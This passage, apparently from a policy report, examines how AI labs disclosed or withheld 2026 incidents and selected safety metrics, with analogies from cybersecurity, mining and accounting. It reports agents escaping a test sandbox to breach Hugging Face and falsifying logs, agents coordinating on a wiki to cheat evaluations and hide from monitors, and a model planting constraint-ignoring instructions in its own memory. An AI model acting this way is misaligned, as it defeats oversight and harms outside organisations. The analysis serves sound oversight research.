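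The researchers conclude that companies withhold the more severe attacks. But a share price may also fall because investors dislike the cover-up, so the larger drop could exaggerate the damage from the attack itself. The sample is biased in the same direction, because outsiders are probably more likely to discover severe attacks, so minor ones that stayed hidden are missing.

Whether the larger drop deters companies from hiding attacks depends on its cause. Suppose companies that disclose an attack lose 0.7% of their value, and companies whose hidden attacks are exposed lose 3.6%. If the difference is investors' punishment for the cover-up, a company expects to lose less by disclosing once the chance of exposure exceeds about 19% (0.7 ÷ 3.6). If the whole 3.6% reflects damage from the attack, the company would lose just as much by disclosing it, so it does better to stay silent unless exposure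 is certain.

Amir and colleagues also used Dye's disclosure model to estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. If 40 of the 100 labs in the earlier example had incidents, Dye's model implies that about eight would disclose them and 32 would stay silent.

The data predate December 2023, when the SEC's four-day deadline for disclosing material cyberattacks took effect. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay whether an attack is material, but the deadline does not start until they have decided.

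Early experience suggests that the threat of punishment for silence can produce too many reports as well as too few. Several companies used the part of the form meant for material attacks to disclose attacks they had not found to be material, perhaps because they feared that the SEC would later disagree with their judgement. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to put such disclosures elsewhere on the form so that investors would not confuse minor attacks with serious ones. Investors got more disclosures but still could not see the attacks that other companies had judged immaterial and kept private.

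The SEC has also punished vague disclosures under its older rules. In October 2024, it fined Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast about $7 million in total for filing reports that misled investors about how the hack of SolarWinds, a software supplier, had affected them. Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew that hackers had got into its systems twice.

### Publicity and mine safety

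Publicity seems to have improved behaviour in American mines. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required companies that file reports with the SEC to disclose their mines' safety records in those reports, even when violations were immaterial. These records are mainly citations from government inspectors for breaking safety rules. The inspectors' agency already published them on its website, usually within a day, so the law brought existing information to a wider audience.

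Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Their earlier working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), estimates that, relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries per hour worked fell by 13%.

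The recorded fall in injuries could have happened because companies reported fewer of them. To reduce this risk, the researchers counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence. Such injuries are hard to hide, and misreporting one can lead to up to five years in prison. The new law also publicised citations and deaths but not ordinary injuries, so it gave companies little extra reason to hide ordinary injuries. However, a mine could still have kept an injury out of the count by bringing the worker back on light duties after six days.

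Inspectors issued the citations, so a company could not lower the number by keeping quiet. But companies had to disclose only severe violations in their financial reports, so they might have persuaded inspectors to downgrade some of these to minor ones. Minor citations should then have risen, or at least not fallen, but they fell too. Severe citations fell slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant, so downgrading may explain some of the decline but not all of it.

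Coal output per hour worked also fell by 7.1% at the affected mines relative to the others, which the researchers estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This is another sign of real change, because lower output is easier to explain if mines took more care than if they only hid injuries.

Public anger after the explosion could have affected well-known public companies more than private ones. To test this, the researchers looked at 2006, when another mining disaster led to a safety law that applied to all mines. The two groups did not respond differently then, which makes anger a less likely explanation for the later gap.

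The pressure may have come from investors. The law required companies to tell investors within four business days when inspectors issued an imminent-danger order. Before the law, these orders appeared only on the agency's website, and share prices showed no clear reaction to them. After the law, share prices fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days when companies announced an order, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

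Companies could not suppress the citations because government inspectors collected them. An AI lab has more control over its incident count. If California published each lab's name and number of reports, investors and customers might punish the labs that looked hardest for incidents. California could more safely publish facts that outsiders establish, such as whether a lab passed an inspection of its monitoring, or that it failed to report an incident that a victim later exposed.

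### Protecting employees as well as companies

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA protects their own licence. Under the AI laws, the company files the report and faces the fine, but an employee will usually be the first to notice a problem. Safe harbours for companies, such as those GovAI proposes to trial, would not stop a manager from blaming that employee.

Most individual aviation reports now reach NASA through companies, which weakens the contrast with aviation. NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, and airlines forward 107,100 of them, or 85%, from their own reporting systems. Pilots must therefore trust their employer as well as NASA. On the railways, protection depends on agreements between the regulator and each company. Few railways joined, so most railway workers never had the protection, and NASA expects only about 4,000 railway reports a year.

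In aviation, the FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and its own staff, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. An AI equivalent might need to cover engineers who train models, contractors who test them and customers' staff who use them.

California's SB 53 protects a much smaller group: employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. Large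 developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and normally share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter.

This protection might not cover an engineer outside the safety team, who might be the first to notice strange behaviour. It also might not cover a safety employee who reports a near miss that involves neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of the law. Cal OES takes incident reports from the public, but it is not on the list of recipients to whom employees' reports are protected. An older California law partly fills these gaps by protecting employees who report suspected violations to any government agency, but it does not cover reports of events that break no law.

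SB 53 also does not protect people from the consequences of an honest mistake, which is the protection that attracts pilots to NASA's system. If an engineer accidentally gives an agent access to a live network and then reports it, the company cannot punish the engineer for a protected disclosure, but it may still discipline them for the mistake.

The EU's protection covers more people. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a confidential channel through which anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report such breaches, including contractors and former employees, from retaliation. But the channel is for suspected breaches, so it is better suited to exposing a company that hid an incident than to collecting staff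 reports of their own errors and near misses.

Anonymity will be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. NASA can remove the airline's name and flight number from a report about a missed altitude, and thousands of pilots could have written what remains. At an AI lab, only a few people may know what an agent did on a particular night, so their employer could guess from the description alone who reported it.

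## What AI labs disclosed and withheld in 2026

Between spring and autumn 2026, AI agents from several leading labs accessed external computer systems that their developers had not meant them to use, mostly during training or testing. Enough has since come out to compare what the labs knew with what they told the authorities and the public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | Who made it public | Authority told | Lab's label |
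|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Saw agents escaping in late May; linked the breach to its own test in July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI days later | EU AI Office, law enforcement | Security issue, later misalignment |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring, for about two months | At least weeks before it came out | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | European Commission, date undisclosed | Misalignment |
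| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unclear | Outside researchers, 11 September | No formal EU report by 18 September | Harmless use of a public site |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | Unclear | A month before it told the government | Public by 23 September | Australian government | Unclear; apologised for the delay |
| Google: three companies | By late July | Nearly two months before it told the public | Google on 18 September, after a newspaper asked | Unclear | Mistake about a test's scope |
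| Anthropic: three organisations | By summer | Unclear | Anthropic, days after OpenAI's July disclosure | Unclear | Unauthorised access during testing |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | Unclear | Anthropic, October | US government | Unintended action |
| Anthropic: police tip | July | Late September | Anthropic, October | Philadelphia police, early October | Unintended action |

The date the lab found out is unclear for three of the eight incidents, although the deadlines in California's law and the EU's code of practice run from that date.

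### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally restrain them. The models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said a few days later that its models were responsible.

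OpenAI's announcement is only modest evidence of candour, even though no Californian rule required it, because the victim had already gone public and was looking for the cause. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted on a public website. That is stronger evidence of candour, because the incident had no obvious victim who might have exposed it.

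OpenAI also admitted to mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover. It said in its technical report on the breach that it had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). According to Jackson and Ford (2026), *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, OpenAI also missed several chances to spot the agents' activity after an internal team noticed one of them using a message board.

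The technical report was less open about why people at OpenAI acted as they did. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. A month later, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives about weak security months before the breach. According to The Straits Times' version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. METR and Redwood Research could not have settled the matter, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

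### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the law's four kinds of incident are easy to rule out, since nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, a model deceiving its own developer, is harder to rule out because some of the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exemption covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

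If the exemption does not apply, whether the incident had to be reported depends on whether the deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company, which suggests that something worse could follow. But they were trying to cheat on a test, which is far from killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but a neutral reader could have reached the opposite one. A lab with a similar incident can now cite Snow's statement as a reason not to report it.

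Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has announced his own investigation of the case. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

### Whether European law did

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

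They also disagree about when a developer's duties begin. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that the duty to report applies only once a model is on the market. The Commission, however, told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the obligation to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as placing something on the market.

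If the narrower reading is right, a lab could test its most capable model internally for months without having to report anything the model did. That reading would exempt many of the incidents that have caused concern this year. But it might not entirely excuse OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI first blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was not pre-release.

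### The AI Office's requests

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules and sent requests for information. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent them after judging that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

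The judgement was about how much the companies had told the office and does not mean that either broke the law. It is also hard to tell how searching the new questions are. Virkkunen said they covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. According to Soares, the Commission had already sent requests on much the same subjects to more than 30 AI providers by September.

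Still, the requests put more pressure on the companies than a voluntary scheme could, because the Commission can fine providers for incomplete information. In California, nobody has publicly tested the quality of a lab's incident report, since the state decided that the best-known incident did not have to be reported.

### What happened on the German wiki

For about two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that anyone can edit, as a message board. They shared advice on cheating in evaluations and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Published counts of their posts range from about 15,000 to 18,000. People had made only about 20 edits to the site in the decade before, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

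Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed it.

OpenAI almost certainly knew about the wiki before then. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which did not address the accusation against executives.

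It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's confirmation is probably the better evidence, since he spoke for the body that receives the reports and several outlets carried his statement.

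The missing filing date would help show what OpenAI was trying to do. If it filed in June, it was open with the regulator but not with the public. If it filed in September, after Reuters started asking questions, the report may have been damage control. The Commission could settle this by publishing the date, without revealing anything about how the agents behaved.

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the wiki case. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the case does not obviously meet the Act's definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and a mostly abandoned website suffered no serious damage. He adds that under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases, as advocates of protected reporting would want.

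### Was "misalignment" a way to avoid reporting?

OpenAI called the wiki episode an instance of misalignment, meaning its AI had failed to follow human intentions. It said the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. The company added that it was "past time" to define one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

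OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches but none for reporting misalignment. A company can therefore avoid the deadline by relabeling a breach as misalignment. This resembles classification shifting in company accounts.

But the "misalignment" label fits the facts. The agents did not need to break into a site that anyone could edit, and there is no evidence that they stole anything. OpenAI also came to describe the Hugging Face breach this way, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It had already disclosed that breach, so the new label did not help it avoid a report. The label is not especially reassuring either, since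 many customers would worry more about models that ignore what people want than about an ordinary security lapse.

The comparison with accounting is also imperfect because a shifted cost still appears somewhere in the accounts, while the wiki episode did not appear in anything OpenAI had published. The label mainly served to explain the company's silence afterwards.

After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The lack of an industry standard might explain why a company doesn't volunteer information, but not why it refuses to answer a direct question. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against answering while the company faced investigations and possible lawsuits. Even so, if the employees' account is right, this was strategic disclosure.

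A week after the wiki story, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Soares says the Act required one, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

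Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the law fairly narrowly, since it reported only its most serious known incident. That inference is weaker if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, because it would then have reported a fairly mild episode and left out one that, if the researchers are right, was closer to an attack.

### Australia, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It did so by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete an internal investigation.

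A month is twice California's ordinary deadline and ten times the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow, though the incident does not clearly meet any of those states' definitions. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because an early report can contain mistakes. The choice of inbox is harder to defend, because it suggests that the company either had no plan for contacting a foreign government or was in no hurry for anyone important to read the message.

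Google took longer, nearly two months, to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies. When The Wall Street Journal asked, Google said the model had treated its actions as within the scope of the test. That may well be true, but it does not explain why Google waited to tell the public.

Anthropic's October disclosures are better evidence of candour. A model was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form, but it used the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and published it along with several other unintended actions, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

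Anthropic disclosed the incidents openly but not quickly. The first visa applications dated from May, five months before the public heard about them. The Philadelphia police also criticised how long Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip.

According to Hoefer, the White House responded to Anthropic's announcement by warning all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. Other labs might now report sooner, as the White House wants. Or they might become more reluctant to report, because Anthropic volunteered an embarrassing but nearly harmless mistake and received a public warning in return.

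### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, eleven days after confirming the wiki episode, OpenAI announced its own rules for disclosing misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how they work. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams review it, and it goes on to one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for publication |
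|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days, or about 8 calendar days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days, or about 16 calendar days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons. It says it favours transparency even when it isn't sure how significant an incident is. It also wants to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria, implicitly admitting that the current ones leave a lot to judgement. An employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

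On the first two tracks, OpenAI's rules are in some ways stricter than California's. OpenAI's reports are public, whereas reports to Cal OES are confidential, and an incident can qualify under OpenAI's rules even if it harmed nobody. But the Hugging Face, wiki, RubyGems and Medicare incidents all involved third parties, so they would probably have been put on the slowest track. The framework sets firm deadlines for incidents that stay inside the company, but not for many that affect other people.

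This is less perverse than it sounds, because victims can sometimes speak for themselves. The main weakness is that OpenAI's own staff make every decision. If the unnamed employees are right that executives pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki, an employee who is overruled may have to appeal to those executives.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework, all involving unreleased models or training runs. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) lists them. One model added unauthorised instructions, including some to disregard its constraints, to summaries it wrote for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model made up company earnings when it could not find the real figures. In other cases, models uploaded files to public websites or passed messages between training runs that should have been separate.

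No law clearly required OpenAI to publish these cases, and no outsider seemed likely to expose them, so publishing them is stronger evidence of candour than the company's announcement about Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and readers do not know how many others its staff flagged.

The dates also suggest that detection was slow. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date one of the uploads to October 2025. If both accounts are right, OpenAI noticed that upload more than four months after it happened, and the public heard about it after about eleven months.

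### OpenAI's call for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed Wiener's earlier bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI asked for the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents.

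This would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed and give OpenAI more to report. A company that only wanted to keep its incidents quiet would be unlikely to ask for it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who has often criticised OpenAI, welcomed the request because many policymakers still do not realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to ask. If only one lab discloses its incidents, it may lose customers to its rivals, and a law that binds every lab removes this disadvantage. Asking also carried little risk, because California's legislative session was nearly over and it was unclear whether any amendment could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the law stayed the same.

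OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. The wiki episode probably would not, since the site was open to everyone and held no secrets, so OpenAI would not have had to report it. Anthropic's visa applications and the false police tip probably would not qualify either. OpenAI published the definition two weeks before the wiki episode became public, but nobody has shown that the people who wrote it knew about the wiki.

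### How an open lab can look worse

METR keeps a public list of cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. When *Documented AI Agent Incidents* stood at 44 cases, most had come from METR's own tests or from documents that the labs had published:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) | 21 |
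| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the 24 cases from public sources. METR included only incidents that somebody had described in enough detail, so a lab that publishes more will usually appear more often. The counts are therefore not evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that agents from labs with no published cases don't misbehave.

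Suppose two labs each have 30 such incidents. The first publishes detailed accounts of 70% of them and the second of 10%:

| | Open lab | Closed lab |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 30 | 30 |
| Share described in public | 70% | 10% |
| Incidents on the list | 21 | 3 |

The open lab looks seven times worse, although both labs have the same number of incidents. If the closed lab had 60 incidents, twice as many as the open lab, and described 5% of them, it would still have only three on the list. Anthropic's models may also differ from OpenAI's in how they behave or what people use them for, but readers cannot use the list to separate those differences from the effect of publishing more.

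METR's own tests do not provide a fair comparison either. METR found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated, but listed only the 18 cases that looked most interesting after a quick review. It also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

In the two anonymous cases, METR learned about incidents that it might never have seen without confidentiality, but readers cannot tell which companies the incidents came from and so cannot add them to any lab's record.

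## Are published safety metrics chosen to look good?

AI labs publish much more about their models' test results than about incidents. They usually release a document of safety results with a new model, and some also publish long risk assessments. The lab normally chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, so it can make a model look safer without reporting false numbers.

### What California requires labs to publish

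SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*, the report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe what part outside evaluators played. The Act doesn't name the tests a developer must run or set a score a model must reach.

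A lab does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but a large developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to these documents. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A lab that publishes only its better results might break the ban if the omission is material, but the Act does not specify how selective an accurate account can be before it misleads. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

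### How a lab can improve a score without changing the model

The simplest way to make safety metrics look good is to leave out the unfavorable tests. If a lab runs 20 tests and its new model does worse than the old one on four, a report on only the other 16 will show no decline, even though every figure in it is correct.

A lab can also choose how hard its testers try. Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI models, pays people to attack models in public contests. In one set of figures on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 26 models. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once. A lab with similar data could publish either number.

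Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, persistence would change the picture:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% |

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating an approach that will never work. But a lab that reports only the first row tells readers little about a determined attacker.

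Putting little effort into tests for dangerous abilities also makes a model look safer, because a model that fails a task may only have needed better tools or more time. The tests can be too easy as well, and then they don't show how capable the model is. In METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), researchers ran Anthropic's model on 38 of their hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on its abilities.

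Published results also depend on which version of a model the lab tests. A lab may test a model with its safety filters on, while its own staff use it with the filters off. The published result is then accurate for customers but not for internal use, the setting in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Finally, the lab decides which results should cause concern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes the company has made since its previous report to its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A lab can have good reasons to revise a threshold, for instance because its models now pass all the old tests. But readers who compare ratings from before and after a revision can't tell from them whether the risk or the standard has changed.

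SB 53 may even encourage labs to set undemanding standards, because it makes large developers follow frameworks they write themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode AI criticises Anthropic for creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the weaker document contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary for flexibility. Both could be right, since a company that can be fined for breaking its commitments has a reason to commit to less than it intends to do.

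### Adjusted profit figures

Companies have long published flattering measures they designed themselves alongside their official accounts. American companies must report profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but most large ones also announce a "non-GAAP" or adjusted profit, which leaves out costs that managers consider unrepresentative. By 2017, about 97% of S&P 500 companies used at least one non-GAAP measure, according to the research firm Audit Analytics.

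Suppose a company earns $100 million after paying $30 million to close a factory. Its adjusted profit, which leaves out the closing cost, is $130 million. That may be the better guide to next year if the company has no more factories to close, but it is misleading if the company closes one every year. The office-rental company WeWork went much further in 2018, when it gave bond investors a "community adjusted" earnings figure that left out ordinary expenses such as marketing and administration. The adjustment turned a 2017 loss of about $933 million into a gain of $233 million.

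Accounting researchers have found companies' adjusted profits both useful and biased. In 2003, Nilabhra Bhattacharya and colleagues found that adjusted profits were more informative to investors than official operating profits and more likely to persist. The same year, Jeffrey Doyle, Russell Lundholm and Mark Soliman found that companies that excluded more costs from adjusted profits later had lower cash flows, so many of the excluded costs were not one-offs. Investors did not fully allow for this at the time. In 2013, Doyle, Soliman and Ross Jennings reported that managers also define adjusted profit in ways that help them meet analysts' forecasts, though investors partly discount results that beat a forecast this way.

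Regulation helped, but companies seem to have adapted to it. Since 2003, the SEC has required companies to show how they get from the official figure to the adjusted one. Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay found in 2008 that the costs companies excluded after this change were more likely to be temporary overall, and that the companies that stopped publishing adjusted figures had tended to be those whose excluded costs were least temporary. However, companies also seemed to move more of their recurring costs into "special items", a category investors expect to be temporary.

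Investors who distrust a company's adjusted profit can read the GAAP figure, which an auditor has checked. Readers of a lab's safety results usually have no equivalent, because there is no standard set of tests that every lab must run in the same way and publish in full.

### Picking the best of 27 models

The best-documented case of selective score reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures popularity, not safety. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

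Picking the highest score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single version will get its true score on average, but the best of 27 will average about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues checked for luck by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart.

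The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could test versions privately, that they had announced this policy long before, and that new votes after a release correct for early luck. They argued that if versions really differ in quality, choosing the best is no more unfair than a basketball league's best shooter having the highest average. They also disputed some of the researchers' figures.

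The leaderboard operators' reply is persuasive about luck, whose effect fades as votes accumulate, but less persuasive about tailoring. Meta had advertised the second-place score of an experimental Llama 4 version tuned for conversation. When the operators ranked the version that the public could download, it came 32nd. Meta hadn't hidden the difference, since it had labelled the first version experimental, but the operators said Meta should have been clearer and changed their rules. A lab that tested 27 versions of a safety filter and reported the best result would also benefit from luck and tailoring, and there would be no later public votes to correct the effect of luck.

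### How much labs leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the companies and the questions between the two editions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The leading labs they graded tended to score in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

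The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. The 2025 edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline. If the law works, covered companies' scores should rise more on the questions it addresses, such as risk assessment, than on those it doesn't, such as training data.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

Anthropic has let METR compare parts of its published risk assessments with the private versions. The results show that the public evidence can be weaker, or more reassuring, than the evidence inside the company, but not that Anthropic's conclusions are false.

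In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this rating but said the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

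In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for dangerous misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in one of its safety classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other embarrassing admissions, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic would have left these out if it had chosen its disclosures only to look good.

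In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment rating. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

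The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that had made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing a gap in monitoring could help somebody exploit it. But leaving them out made the safeguards look better. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have found a problem that the company had left out of both versions.

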